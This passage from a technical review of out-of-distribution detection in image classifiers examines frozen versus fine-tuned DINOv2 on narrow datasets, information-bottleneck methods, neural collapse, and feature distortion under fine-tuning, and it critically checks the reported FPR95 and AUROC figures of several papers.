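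The outlier sets probably explain much of this. Most of them contain everyday photographs, which resemble a picture of a rock more than a tissue slide. Three of the four photograph datasets also have fewer than 2,500 training images, which makes the Mahalanobis score's covariance matrix harder to estimate. The damage is still real, since frozen DINOv2 separated the same photographs from the outliers with an FPR95 of 7% or less. But the worst losses occur in telling photographs apart by subject, while the theory's standard example, a medical classifier that can't recognise a non-medical image, is close to the best case for DINOv2.

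### What the frozen network misses

Frozen DINOv2's average in-domain FPR95 of 79.7% is poor, which suggests that the strong results Barkley and colleagues got on everyday objects may not carry over to specialised classes. But Domain Bench uses a small version of DINOv2, and a larger or newer network might do better.

The choice of score affects the conclusion here too. Frozen DINOv2's features contain some information about colon tissue subtypes, since the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 73.0% on unseen tissue. Yang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 100% with the Mahalanobis score and conclude that the features contain no such information. But the AUROC with that score was 28.6%, and a detector with no information would get 50%. The AUROC was below 50% because the unseen tissue types tended to lie closer to the known class averages than the known types did.

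Frozen networks can also miss details within familiar classes. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) reports this problem with small lesions in a comparison of five frozen models, one of them pretrained on about 880,000 chest X-rays. To check that the lesions were detectable from the pixels, the study fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each dataset. It tested lesion recognition rather than outlier detection, but it illustrates that broad pretraining discards information too.

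### Using both networks in sequence

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, using the frozen network first and the fine-tuned one second, works as follows:

- They compute each training image's distance to its 50th nearest neighbour in frozen DINOv2's representation, and set a threshold that 99% of the training images fall below.
- The domain filter flags any new image whose distance exceeds this threshold.
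- The remaining images go to the fine-tuned network, which applies an ordinary detection score.

Yang and colleagues argue that averaging the two networks' scores, as GNOME does for text, would let each network's weak score dilute the other's strong one.

When the second stage used the nearest-neighbour score, the filter cut the ResNet-50's out-of-domain FPR95 from 25.8% to 2.5% but hardly changed its in-domain FPR95 (64.4% and 64.3%). With ReAct on colon tissue, the filter cut out-of-domain FPR95 from 61.2% to 0.7%. The filter improved nearest-neighbour detection in all five selections of classes for every combination of dataset and network.

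However, the filter rejects about 1% of normal images by design, and it can mask the fine-tuned network's more accurate detection. With the filter, fine-tuned DINOv2's in-domain FPR95 rose from 77.6% to 87.5% on butterflies and from 69.7% to 82.6% on playing cards.

The filter failed most clearly on Rock, where it reduced the out-of-domain FPR95 only from 61.8% to 52.5%, even though frozen DINOv2 alone achieved 6.6%. The dataset mixes close-ups of minerals with rock formations in landscapes, and its marble class includes a kitchen countertop. Such images are far from their neighbours, so a threshold that admits 99% of the training set has to be loose. The threshold was about 1.78 for Rock, compared with 0.47 for Colon and 1.08 for Food. Admitting only 98% of the training images cut the FPR95 to 27.9%.

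The filter's success shows that frozen DINOv2 has domain information that the second detector fails to use. Yang and colleagues also regard it as strong support for their theory, but adding a good detector to a poor one should help whether the poor one failed because of lost information, an unsuitable score or a damaging learning rate.

### The geometric argument

*Beyond the Class Subspace* restates the explanation in terms of variance, which is easier to measure than mutual information. Suppose a classifier has $C$ classes. The spread of its representations has two parts, the differences between class averages and the variation within each class:

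$$\Sigma=\Sigma_{\text{between}}+\Sigma_{\text{within}}.$$

The averages of $C$ classes are $C$ points, so they differ along at most $C-1$ directions, whereas a ResNet-50 representation has 2,048 dimensions. The classification loss rewards separating these averages but does little to preserve variation within a class or features that all the classes share. Weight decay and similar pressures then shrink the unused directions. In the extreme case, called neural collapse, only the directions that separate the class averages remain.

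Let $P$ project a representation onto the dominant directions, and let $P_\perp$ give the remainder. For any two representations $a$ and $b$,

$$\bigl|\,\lVert a-b\rVert-\lVert Pa-Pb\rVert\,\bigr|\le\lVert P_\perp(a-b)\rVert.$$

If the remainder is tiny for both, their distance depends almost entirely on the class directions. An outlier that looks like a normal image in those directions then gets a normal nearest-neighbour score. It also gets normal logits if the final layer responds only to those directions.

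The Mahalanobis score should avoid this problem because it gives more weight to directions in which normal images hardly vary. If normal images have a standard deviation of 0.001 in some direction, an outlier's displacement of 0.02 equals 20 standard deviations and adds 400 to the squared distance. But implementations often add a small constant to every variance to keep the calculation stable. With a constant of 0.01, the same displacement adds only 0.04. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude that this score also fails when the remainder is small enough.

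They illustrate the training process with a linear model whose input combines a class signal with unrelated variation. With a penalty on large weights, the best solution ignores every direction except the one that carries the class signal. An outlier that differs from a normal input only in the ignored directions therefore gets the same representation as that input. This result depends on the penalty, just as the result in the two-bit example depended on weight decay.

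This claim is weaker than the collapse theorem and more believable. Shrinking a direction to a thousandth of its size hides it from a nearest-neighbour score, but in a network without noise it removes no information. The argument also depends on outliers having little energy (average squared length) in the remainder, and the paper's measurements raise doubts about that. Outliers had more energy there than normal images did in 28 of 30 experiments on the datasets with the most severe collapse. The small remaining signal was still usable, since virtual-logit matching, which uses the length of the remainder directly, was among the best of the eight scores in the study.

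### Collapse doesn't predict detection

Effective rank measures how many directions carry appreciable variance. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance in direction $i$,

$$r_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr).$$

Four directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the variance and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

Yang and colleagues call a network severely collapsed when its effective rank is close to the number of training classes. Six of the eight fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks met this criterion.

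| Training data | Training classes | Effective rank | Out-of-domain FPR95, MSP | Out-of-domain FPR95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 6 | 5.2 | 53.0% | 12.7% |
| Fashion | 7 | 6.2 | 19.7% | 6.3% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 63.7% | 52.2% |
| Tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 76.7% | 3.7% |
| Yoga | 4 | 4.5 | 34.8% | 30.2% |
| EuroSAT | 7 | 8.1 | 49.8% | 13.7% |
| Garbage | 6 | 79.0 | 34.7% | 14.5% |
| Rock | 5 | 307.9 | 71.3% | 46.5% |

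The measurements confirm that training on narrow data can collapse a representation into very few directions, but they don't show that this collapse causes the detection failures. Rock had by far the least collapsed representation and some of the worst detection, while Tissue was severely collapsed and had the best Mahalanobis result. The rank correlation between the Mahalanobis FPR95 and the ratio of effective rank to classes is 0.43, so the less collapsed networks tended to do slightly worse. Eight datasets are too few to establish that trend, but the results don't support the prediction that more collapsed networks do worse.

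A better test would follow one network through training. Yang and colleagues state that when they fine-tuned DINOv2 on narrow data, its effective rank fell while FPR95 tended to rise. They publish no epoch-by-epoch figures for either, so readers can't tell how closely the two moved together or whether the rank fell first.

### Teacher-Guided Training

If lost directions cause the problem, restoring them during training should reduce it. Teacher-Guided Training tries to do this with frozen DINOv2 as the teacher. For each training image, it takes the teacher's representation and removes the directions that separate the class averages. The remaining vector $u(x)$ describes other properties of the image, such as its style and how it was taken. The network being trained, called the student, has to predict this vector from its own representation $z$ with a small additional module $h$, while it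 also learns to classify:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[1-\cos\bigl(h(z),u(x)\bigr)\bigr].$$

$\lambda$ was 1 in the main experiments. The teacher and the additional module are not needed after training, so the classifier takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

For the ResNet-50, Yang and colleagues report that the method cut average out-of-domain FPR95 by 11 to 13 points with the Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and virtual-logit scores. The size of this gain is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The nearest-neighbour results for individual datasets match the reported 12.3-point fall, from 35.0% to 22.7%. But the individual Mahalanobis results average 22.5% without the teacher and 15.6% with it, a fall of 6.9 points rather than the reported 11.6. The in-domain gain for Mahalanobis is also about 5 points rather than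 11.

The improvement was large on some datasets. The Mahalanobis FPR95 fell from 12.7% to 0.7% on Colon and from 13.7% to 1.8% on EuroSAT. Confidence scores were less dependable, and the FPR95 of MSP rose from 19.7% to 53.7% on Fashion. FPR95 also depended on the weight $\lambda$. With the energy score on EuroSAT, it was 21.3% at $\lambda = 0.5$, 10.3% at $\lambda = 1$ and 23.1% at $\lambda = 1.5$.

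Yang and colleagues argue that detection improved in proportion to the gain in effective rank, but their chart of this relation covers only five of the eight datasets. Yoga, which the chart omits, is a counterexample. Its effective rank rose from 4.5 to 47.0, but its Mahalanobis FPR95 worsened slightly, from 30.2% to 31.7%.

The teacher also transfers knowledge from a stronger network. Classification accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.2% on Rock and from 52.9% to 57.8% on Food, so the ResNet-50 evidently learned better features in general. Some of the improvement in detection may have come from these better features rather than from preserving domain features.

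Fine-tuning DINOv2 with its own frozen copy as the teacher avoids this difficulty, because the student starts as a copy of the teacher. But the gain almost disappeared, with FPR95 falling only from 31.9% to 30.0% with nearest neighbour and from 22.3% to 21.5% with Mahalanobis. The frozen network's FPR95 with Mahalanobis was 1.1%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra objective had little effect because the student's representation already agreed with the teacher's. If they are right, the fine-tuned student kept most of the teacher's domain features and still detected outliers badly, so the loss of those features is unlikely to be the main cause of poor detection.

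### Evidence from other groups

No outside group appears to have repeated these experiments. The two papers share authors, most of their datasets and some of their results, so they aren't independent. Other researchers have tested detectors on medical images, but with different aims.

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, used chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides as training data. The detectors they tested did well on some kinds of outlier but failed to detect outliers that resembled the training data. Unseen classes were also the harder problem in Domain Bench, where average FPR95 was higher on in-domain outliers with every network and score. Cao and colleagues got the best average accuracy from a simple two-way classifier on the network's features, which is consistent with the features holding useful information that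 the standard scores miss.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark that covers tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. It compares 24 detection scores, and those that do best on everyday photographs are often not the best on medical images. This supports the view that results from broad benchmarks don't carry over to narrow tasks. The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because it compares detection scores rather than the same network before and after fine-tuning.

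Gutbrod and colleagues also question the use of natural photographs as outliers for medical systems, since a hospital's classifier is unlikely to receive them. Even their most distant outliers are medical, such as heart and abdominal scans given to a classifier of brain scans. Seven of Domain Bench's eight out-of-domain sets contain no medical images, so its averages are weak evidence about the mistakes a hospital would face. Comparing frozen and gently fine-tuned versions of one network on OpenMIBOOD would be a more realistic test.

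## Experiments that make networks keep more or less information

If fine-tuned networks miss outliers because they have discarded information, forcing a network to discard more should make detection worse, and restoring information should improve it. Researchers have tried both, but some who made networks discard more information expected this to improve detection.

*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (Fischer, 2020) proposed that poor outlier detection, overconfidence, memorisation of wrong labels and vulnerability to attack all arise because networks keep too much information about their training data. An attacker, for example, can exploit fragile details that help only a little with classification. For detection, the case for compression is more practical. A compressed representation can have very few dimensions, which makes it easier to learn what normal inputs look like.

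### The variational information bottleneck

The information-bottleneck loss is usually too hard to calculate exactly, so the variational information bottleneck (VIB) replaces it with an approximation that a network can be trained to minimise.

The network's encoder turns each image $x$ into a probability distribution $e(z\mid x)$ over codes rather than a single representation. It draws a code $z$ from this distribution, and a classifier $q(y\mid z)$ predicts the label from the code. The network also learns a distribution $m(z)$ that describes the codes of all training images together. The loss is

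$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VIB}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e(z\mid x)}{m(z)}-\beta\log q(y\mid z)\right].$$

As in the exact loss, a smaller $\beta$ means stronger compression. The first term, averaged over the codes of one image, is that image's rate $R(x)$. The average rate over the training images is an upper bound on $I(X;Z)$, so reducing it compresses the representation.

The rate also serves as an outlier score. Suppose $m$ is a standard normal distribution in one dimension, and the encoder gives two images normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.5. The image whose distribution is centred on 1 has a rate of 1.2 bits. The other is centred on 4, where training codes are rare, and has a rate of 12 bits, so the detector flags it.

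*Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and Dillon, 2018) tested this on Fashion-MNIST, the small greyscale pictures of clothing that also appear in Domain Bench. Its codes had three dimensions, compared with 128 for an ordinary network's representation, but accuracy was almost the same (92.8% and 92.9%). The outliers were random noise, handwritten digits, and clothing pictures flipped left to right or upside down.

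The next table shows AUROC. The entropy score measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities over the classes. The second column uses the same ordinary network with its logits divided by 100 (temperature scaling).

| Outliers | Ordinary network, entropy | Ordinary network, entropy with temperature scaling | VIB, entropy | VIB, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 87.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.6% |
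| Digits | 73.2% | 88.9% | 83.2% | 92.7% |
| Flipped left to right | 66.0% | 67.8% | 65.7% | 68.7% |
| Upside down | 85.6% | 92.1% | 86.4% | 89.7% |

The rate beat the ordinary network's unscaled entropy on every set. But temperature scaling, which needs no retraining, beat the rate on noise and upside-down clothes. When both networks were scored by unscaled entropy, compression made a clear difference only for digits. Much of the method's advantage therefore came from its better score. The study did not apply a distance-based score to the ordinary network.

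### Varying the strength of compression

Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) penalises only the information about the input that the label does not account for:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CEB}}=I(X;Z\mid Y)-\gamma I(Z;Y),\qquad I(X;Z\mid Y)=I(X;Z)-I(Z;Y).$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the ordinary bottleneck loss with $\beta=\gamma+1$, but the two methods approximate this loss differently. VIB compares an image's code with the codes of all images. CEB gets a tighter estimate by comparing it with the codes of images in the same class.

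Fischer controls compression with $\rho=\ln\gamma$. At $\rho=0$, $\beta$ is 2 and the target is a representation that carries exactly the label's information. At $\rho=4$, $\beta$ is about 56 and the network can keep much more information. Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that every $\beta$ above 1 has the same theoretical optimum when each image has one definite label, so $\rho$ matters only because real networks fall short of that optimum.

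Fischer trained 60 networks on Fashion-MNIST: four ordinary ones, and four for each method at each whole-number $\rho$ from −1 to 5. The paper reports detection results for four of these types of network. The table shows FPR95, using entropy as the detection score for the ordinary network and the rate for the others.

| Outliers | Ordinary | VIB, $\rho=4$ | VIB, $\rho=0$ | CEB, $\rho=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
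| Noise | 35.8% | 0.0% | 80.6% | 0.0% |
| Digits | 59.0% | 0.0% | 12.3% | 0.1% |
| Upside-down clothes | 66.8% | 0.0% | 17.3% | 0.0% |
| Images altered by an attacker | 15.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The weakly compressed VIB network detected all four kinds of outlier almost perfectly, and stronger compression made VIB worse on three of them. Fischer concluded that keeping more than the label's information may not harm detection, but keeping too little does. The detection results therefore don't support the paper's general hypothesis that networks fail because they keep too much information.

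Other experiments gave the hypothesis more support. The attack succeeded on 100% of attempts against the ordinary network, 55.2% against VIB at $\rho=4$ and 35.8% against either method at $\rho=0$. Compressed networks with $\rho$ below 6 never learned randomly assigned labels, while ordinary networks always did.

The detection figures need some caution because the paper's FPR95 and AUROC values are inconsistent on some outlier sets. For VIB at $\rho=0$ on upside-down clothes, an FPR95 of 17.3% means that 82.7% of outliers score higher than 95% of normal images. AUROC must then be at least 78.6%, but the paper gives 52.7%. VIB's results on the digits and CEB's results on both sets have the same problem. The comparison on noise does not.

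Later results suggest that VIB has a modest effect on larger images. Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023, *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and used the maximum softmax probability to detect out-of-distribution images. VIB raised AUROC from 94% to 95% on house numbers and from 86% to 88% on CIFAR-100, though it gained 12 points on photographs of faces. *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023) lists an AUROC of 98.5% on CIFAR-100 for a pretrained Vision Transformer that Fort and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Architecture and pretraining appear to matter far more than this form of compression.

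### A second network for neglected features

Other researchers make the opposite diagnosis and try to recover information that a classifier has discarded. Zhao and Cao (2022), in *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that a classifier relies on the features most strongly tied to the label and neglects weaker ones. A network might recognise dogs by their heads and ignore their bodies. It would then confidently label an outlier with a dog-like head as a dog, even though the rest of the image doesn't fit.

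Their method trains a second network on the same images and labels but pushes its representation away from the first network's. If $d$ is the first network's representation of an image, the second builds its own representation $c$ from random candidates $z$:

$$c=\mathbb{E}_z\left[(1-\epsilon\,z^{\top}d)\,z\right].$$

Candidates that resemble $d$ get less weight. The detector averages the two networks' class probabilities and takes the largest. If the networks disagree about the class, this maximum is low, which is a sign that the input is out-of-distribution.

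With ResNet-18 networks and eight outlier sets, the method raised average AUROC from 78.7% to 81.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.2% to 76.9% on Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Ordinary ensembles of five networks did almost as well. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the method becomes an ensemble of two independent networks, so the relevant gain is its improvement over such an ensemble. On its own, the second network detected outliers only slightly better than the first.

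Zhao and Cao's information-theoretic argument for the method is also weak, because it assumes that the two representations split the label's information between them. If the head and the body each identify the class, each carries all 3.3 bits of a ten-class label, and the two amounts can't add up to 3.3. Redundancy explains the method better, because a second clue can expose an outlier even if it adds no new information about a normal image's label.

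The method recovers neglected class features, but the explanation for fine-tuning concerns features that all the classes share. Training does not encourage the second network to learn these shared features any more than it encourages the first to.

### Keeping what the label doesn't need

The nuisance-extended bottleneck of Jeong and colleagues comes closer to testing that explanation. It divides the representation into a part $z$ for the label and a part $z_n$ for everything else, called the nuisance, and maximises

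$$I(z;y)-\beta I(x;z)-I(z_n;y)+\alpha I(x;z,z_n).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the compression term, so a larger value means stronger compression. The third term keeps label information out of the nuisance part, and the last favors representations whose two parts together preserve the input.

A decoder reconstructs the image from both parts. A small classifier learns to predict the label from the nuisance part, $z_n$, while the encoder learns to make it fail. Further training pushes the two parts to be independent and to follow a standard normal distribution. At test time, an input whose nuisance part is far from zero may be out-of-distribution, even if its class looks obvious.

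Teacher-Guided Training has a similar aim, but it takes the extra information from a frozen pretrained network, while this method learns it from the task's own images. The table shows AUROC for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. All four rows use a score based on the full set of class probabilities, and the last row adds the nuisance score.

| Method | House numbers | LSUN scenes | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Faces |
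|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96% | 95% | 94% | 86% | 61% |
| VIB | 97% | 96% | 94% | 88% | 78% |
| Nuisance-extended, class score only | 90% | 95% | 92% | 86% | 80% |
| Nuisance-extended, both scores | 98% | 99% | 99% | 86% | 79% |

The last two rows use the same network and differ only in the nuisance score. The nuisance score improved detection by 4–8 points on house numbers, scenes and ImageNet images, but not on CIFAR-100, whose images come from the same kind of source as the training set. The bottleneck explanation predicts this if information unrelated to the label reveals a change of domain but not an unfamiliar class. Faces are an exception, because the nuisance score didn't help detect them.

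Compared with ordinary training, the gain was only 2 points on house numbers and 5 on ImageNet images, because the class score alone had become worse on both. Jeong and colleagues also used a harder benchmark that counts blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images as normal, along with ImageNet pictures of similar classes. On it, the nuisance score raised AUROC from 75.0% to 88.9% on textures, but only from 84.6% to 84.9% on pictures of clothing.

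### Compressing towards the difference between normal inputs and outliers

A bottleneck discards whatever is irrelevant to a chosen variable, and that variable need not be the class. Mondal, Jiang and Sundaramoorthi (2025), in *A Variational Information Theoretic Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a variable $O$ that records whether an input is an outlier. They leave the trained network unchanged and convert its activations $Z$ into new features $\tilde Z$ by minimising

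$$-D+\alpha\left[I(Z;\tilde Z)-\beta I(\tilde Z;O)\right],$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the new features' distributions are for normal inputs and outliers. The first term in brackets favours compression, and the second preserves information about whether the input is an outlier.

The solution depends on the distribution of outliers, which is unknown in practice. Mondal and colleagues therefore solved the problem for three assumed distributions, treating each activation separately. With strong compression, the best function clipped large activations, as ReAct does. When extreme values were common among the assumed outliers, it also set small activations to zero. Mondal and colleagues combined these shapes into one adjustable function and used its output to compute the energy score.

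On ImageNet, average FPR95 over eight outlier sets fell from 61.0% to 35.8% for a ResNet-50 and from 74.0% to 67.7% for a Vision Transformer. ReAct reached 42.3% for the ResNet-50 and 73.8% for the Vision Transformer. For ImageNet, Mondal and colleagues tuned the function on Gaussian noise, so those results did not depend on access to the test outliers. For CIFAR, they tuned it on part of iSUN, a collection of scene images that was also one of the test sets.

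They then made outliers by adding noise of increasing strength to ImageNet pictures. The noisier the outliers, the more compression the best function applied.

Discarding information can thus improve a detector, even though, by the data-processing inequality, the clipped activations contain no more information about whether an input is an outlier than the original ones did. The original ResNet-50 representation must already have held the information that lowered FPR95 by 25 points, but the plain energy score did not use it.

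### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is a geometric form of compression. In its complete form, it has four properties:

- All examples of a class have the same representation.
- The class averages are equally far from their common centre and as widely separated in angle as possible. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, and its angles are 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.
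- The final layer's weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's average.
- The classifier simply chooses the nearest class average.

A common measure of the first property compares the spread within $C$ classes with the spread between their averages:

$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac{1}{C}\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\right).$$

The dagger denotes a generalised inverse, and lower values mean more collapse.

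Some detectors use this geometry. *NECO* (2023) reports that outliers' representations become more perpendicular to those of the training classes as training continues, and bases a score on this. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, Liu and Qin (2025) show that the representations of normal inputs, once suitably centred, cluster around the final layer's weight vectors, and they build their detector on that alignment. Both detectors work only if outliers stay out of the collapsed clusters. *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the network on auxiliary outliers to separate outliers from normal inputs.

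Haas and colleagues found one way that collapse does harm. Cross-entropy training pushes all representations towards the same length, so the length stops reflecting how familiar an image is. In their ordinary ResNet-18, the average length was similar for CIFAR-10 images, house numbers, scrambled images and noise.

As a remedy, Haas and colleagues scale each representation to length one during training, before the final layer, and use its original length as the score when testing. The loss then doesn't depend on the original length, so each change to a representation is perpendicular to it and makes it slightly longer. For example, a perpendicular step of 1 extends a vector of length 10 to about 10.05. Images whose representations change most during training therefore end up with the longest representations. Haas and colleagues suggest that these images contain common features that the network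 has often adjusted to.

The effect varied with the training data, as the AUROC of the length score for ResNet-18 shows:

| Training data | Outliers | Ordinary training | Scaled during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 77.8% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 81.0% | 88.7% |
| German traffic signs | House numbers | 50.5% | 95.6% |
| German traffic signs | CIFAR-100 | 45.7% | 93.6% |
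| Tiny ImageNet | House numbers | 65.7% | 85.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 63.5% | 62.0% |

Traffic signs are a narrow dataset, and without scaling, the length of the representation contained no useful information about outliers. Its direction could still have contained that information, so this result doesn't show that the representation as a whole had lost it.

Earlier work by the same group suggests that neural collapse does not always harm detection. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the same scaling makes collapse happen sooner and improves detection. Their detection score depended on the representation's direction, not its length. Collapse can therefore accompany better detection by direction while making the lengths of an ordinary network's representations less informative.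 The paper doesn't claim that collapse is the only mechanism.

### Varying collapse on purpose

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, built networks with different amounts of collapse in different layers. An added loss on the encoder limits collapse by pushing each representation away from its nearest neighbour. The encoder's output then passes through a two-layer projector with fixed weights that encourage a simplex arrangement.

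The networks were trained on 100 ImageNet classes, and detection was measured with the energy score on eight outlier sets, including birds, flowers, aircraft and NINCO. A small classifier was also trained on each representation to recognise the classes within the outlier sets. The table shows the averages.

| Network and layer | NC1 | FPR95 | Error on the new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
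| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet-18, encoder | 1.76 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-18, projector | 0.34 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| Small Vision Transformer, encoder | 5.77 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| Small Vision Transformer, projector | 2.75 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

In all three networks, the more collapsed layer detected outliers better but was worse for learning new classes. Harun and colleagues conclude that collapse improves detection. However, the projector computes its output from the encoder's, so its output can't contain more information about outliers than the encoder's does. The encoder kept more usable detail about the unfamiliar images, but the energy score used that detail poorly.

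Other comparisons in the paper don't follow the rule. An ordinary VGG17 was more collapsed than the new encoder, with an NC1 of 0.77, but its FPR95 was 94.9%, about the same as guessing. A one-layer projector had nearly the same NC1 (0.38) as the two-layer one, but its FPR95 was 87.4%. For the Vision Transformer, the full method reduced collapse relative to ordinary training and still improved detection.

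Using the energy score may have exaggerated the benefit of the projector. All the networks were trained with label smoothing, which Xiong and colleagues found to damage scores based on logits, such as energy, while leaving nearest-neighbour distance almost unaffected. Harun and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 had an FPR95 of 97.4%, slightly worse than guessing. Repeating the comparison with a distance-based score would show whether collapse helps detection in general or mainly offsets the damage to the energy score.

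### Can the results be reconciled?

The choice of score explains much of the disagreement. Clipping activations and adding a projector both discard information after the encoder has processed the image, so their success is compatible with the view that losing information harms the best possible detector. But their success rules out the simpler prediction that every loss of information makes an actual detector worse.

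The type of information also matters. The nuisance score helped detect several outliers from other sources but not CIFAR-100, which resembles the pattern in frozen and fine-tuned models. But none of these experiments varied the compression penalty while fine-tuning a broadly pretrained network on a narrow task, so they don't show that the same loss of information causes the damage in fine-tuning.

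Fischer's results are harder to reconcile with an explanation based on the amount of information kept. At $\rho=0$, VIB and CEB networks had the same architecture and training data, and both kept an estimated 3.3 bits or so of information about the input, as much as the label contains. Yet with the rate as the score, VIB accepted 80.6% of noise images and CEB accepted none. VIB was also less accurate, so some of its 3.3 bits were probably not about the label, but that does not explain how CEB could compress so strongly and still detect noise.

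As in the two-bit example, limiting the information a network keeps about training images does not determine where it places inputs unlike them, so CEB may have placed noise far from the codes of clothing while VIB did not. Fischer did not report where the outliers' codes lay, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

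## Feature distortion and forgetting as other explanations

Fine-tuning could make a network worse at detecting outliers without compressing anything. It might change the features of familiar inputs but leave those of unfamiliar inputs unchanged, so that the same output layer no longer fits both. It might also overwrite what the network learned in pretraining, even if discarding it doesn't help with the new task. Researchers developed both ideas mainly to explain drops in accuracy, so applying them to outlier detection is an extrapolation.

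### Feature distortion in two dimensions

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a two-layer linear network. The pretrained layer $B$ turns an input $x$ into features $Bx$, and a new output layer $v$ turns these into a prediction $v^\top Bx$. For a training example with the correct answer $y$, the gradient of the squared error is

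$$\nabla_B\,(v^\top Bx-y)^2=2\,(v^\top Bx-y)\,v\,x^\top.$$

If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input $x$, no gradient step changes $Bu$, because $x^\top u=0$. Fine-tuning therefore changes features only in the directions that the training inputs span. The output layer adapts to the changed features, but inputs outside the span still have the old ones.

Suppose the correct answer is $3x_1+4x_2$. Pretraining has found the feature $0.6x_1+0.8x_2$, which only needs to be multiplied by 5. But $x_2$ is 0 in all the fine-tuning data, so those data show only that the answer is $3x_1$. Linear probing keeps the feature and learns the multiplier 5, which gives the correct answer for every input.

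Full fine-tuning starts with a multiplier of 0 and adjusts it together with the feature. With very small steps, it ends with a multiplier of about 1.68 and the feature $1.78x_1+0.8x_2$, so the network computes roughly $3x_1+1.34x_2$. This fits the training data perfectly, but the output for the input (0, 1) is 1.34 instead of 4. Stopping early would not help, because the multiplier rises throughout training, so this error is smallest at the end.

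Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the pretrained features are good enough and the shifted data include directions outside the span, fine-tuning from a random or zero output layer never reaches a low error on the shifted data. Their remedy, LP-FT, fits the output layer by linear probing before fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, the multiplier then starts at 5 and the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning doesn't change the feature.

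The example also shows how distortion might harm detection. Suppose $x_1$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the familiar data, and an outlier has $x_1=0$ and $x_2=3$. The outlier's feature is 2.4 both before and after fine-tuning. But the feature's standard deviation on the familiar data grows from 0.6 to 1.78, so the outlier goes from 4 standard deviations above the mean to 1.3. A distance-based score would now probably miss it, although the network responds to $x_2$ exactly as before.

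### Accuracy on ten shifted datasets

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on deep networks pretrained without class labels. The table shows accuracy on five of the ten shifted datasets and the average over all ten.

| Training data and shifted test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, then a close replica of it | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, then STL photographs | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
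| Animals, then other types of the same animals | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Sketches, then photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Satellite images of North America, then of Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Average of all ten shifts | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on unshifted data (an average of 85.1% against 82.9%) but less accurate on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were datasets built to closely resemble the training data. As the theory predicts, early stopping didn't remove the disadvantage. Even when the researchers used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and linear probing 67.1%. Linear probing's advantage depended on good pretraining. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning was more accurate on the shifted animal images (71%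 against 66%).

The direct measurements of feature change support the theory less clearly. On the animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the representations of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. In the linear theory, features outside the training span don't move at all. The dataset is a weak test of that prediction, since pictures of black bears and brown bears probably vary in many of the same directions. LP-FT moved both groups at least 17 times less than ordinary fine-tuning, so it may work simply because it changes the network less.

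A study of language models, *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024), also found smaller feature changes with LP-FT. But LP-FT did worse than two other methods in *SAFT* (2024). CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet had an average accuracy on four shifted datasets of 54.1% with LP-FT, 60.5% with LoRA, and 60.6% with WiSE-FT, which averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that LP-FT often lowers accuracy when the target task has little data.

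### The same remedy applied to detection

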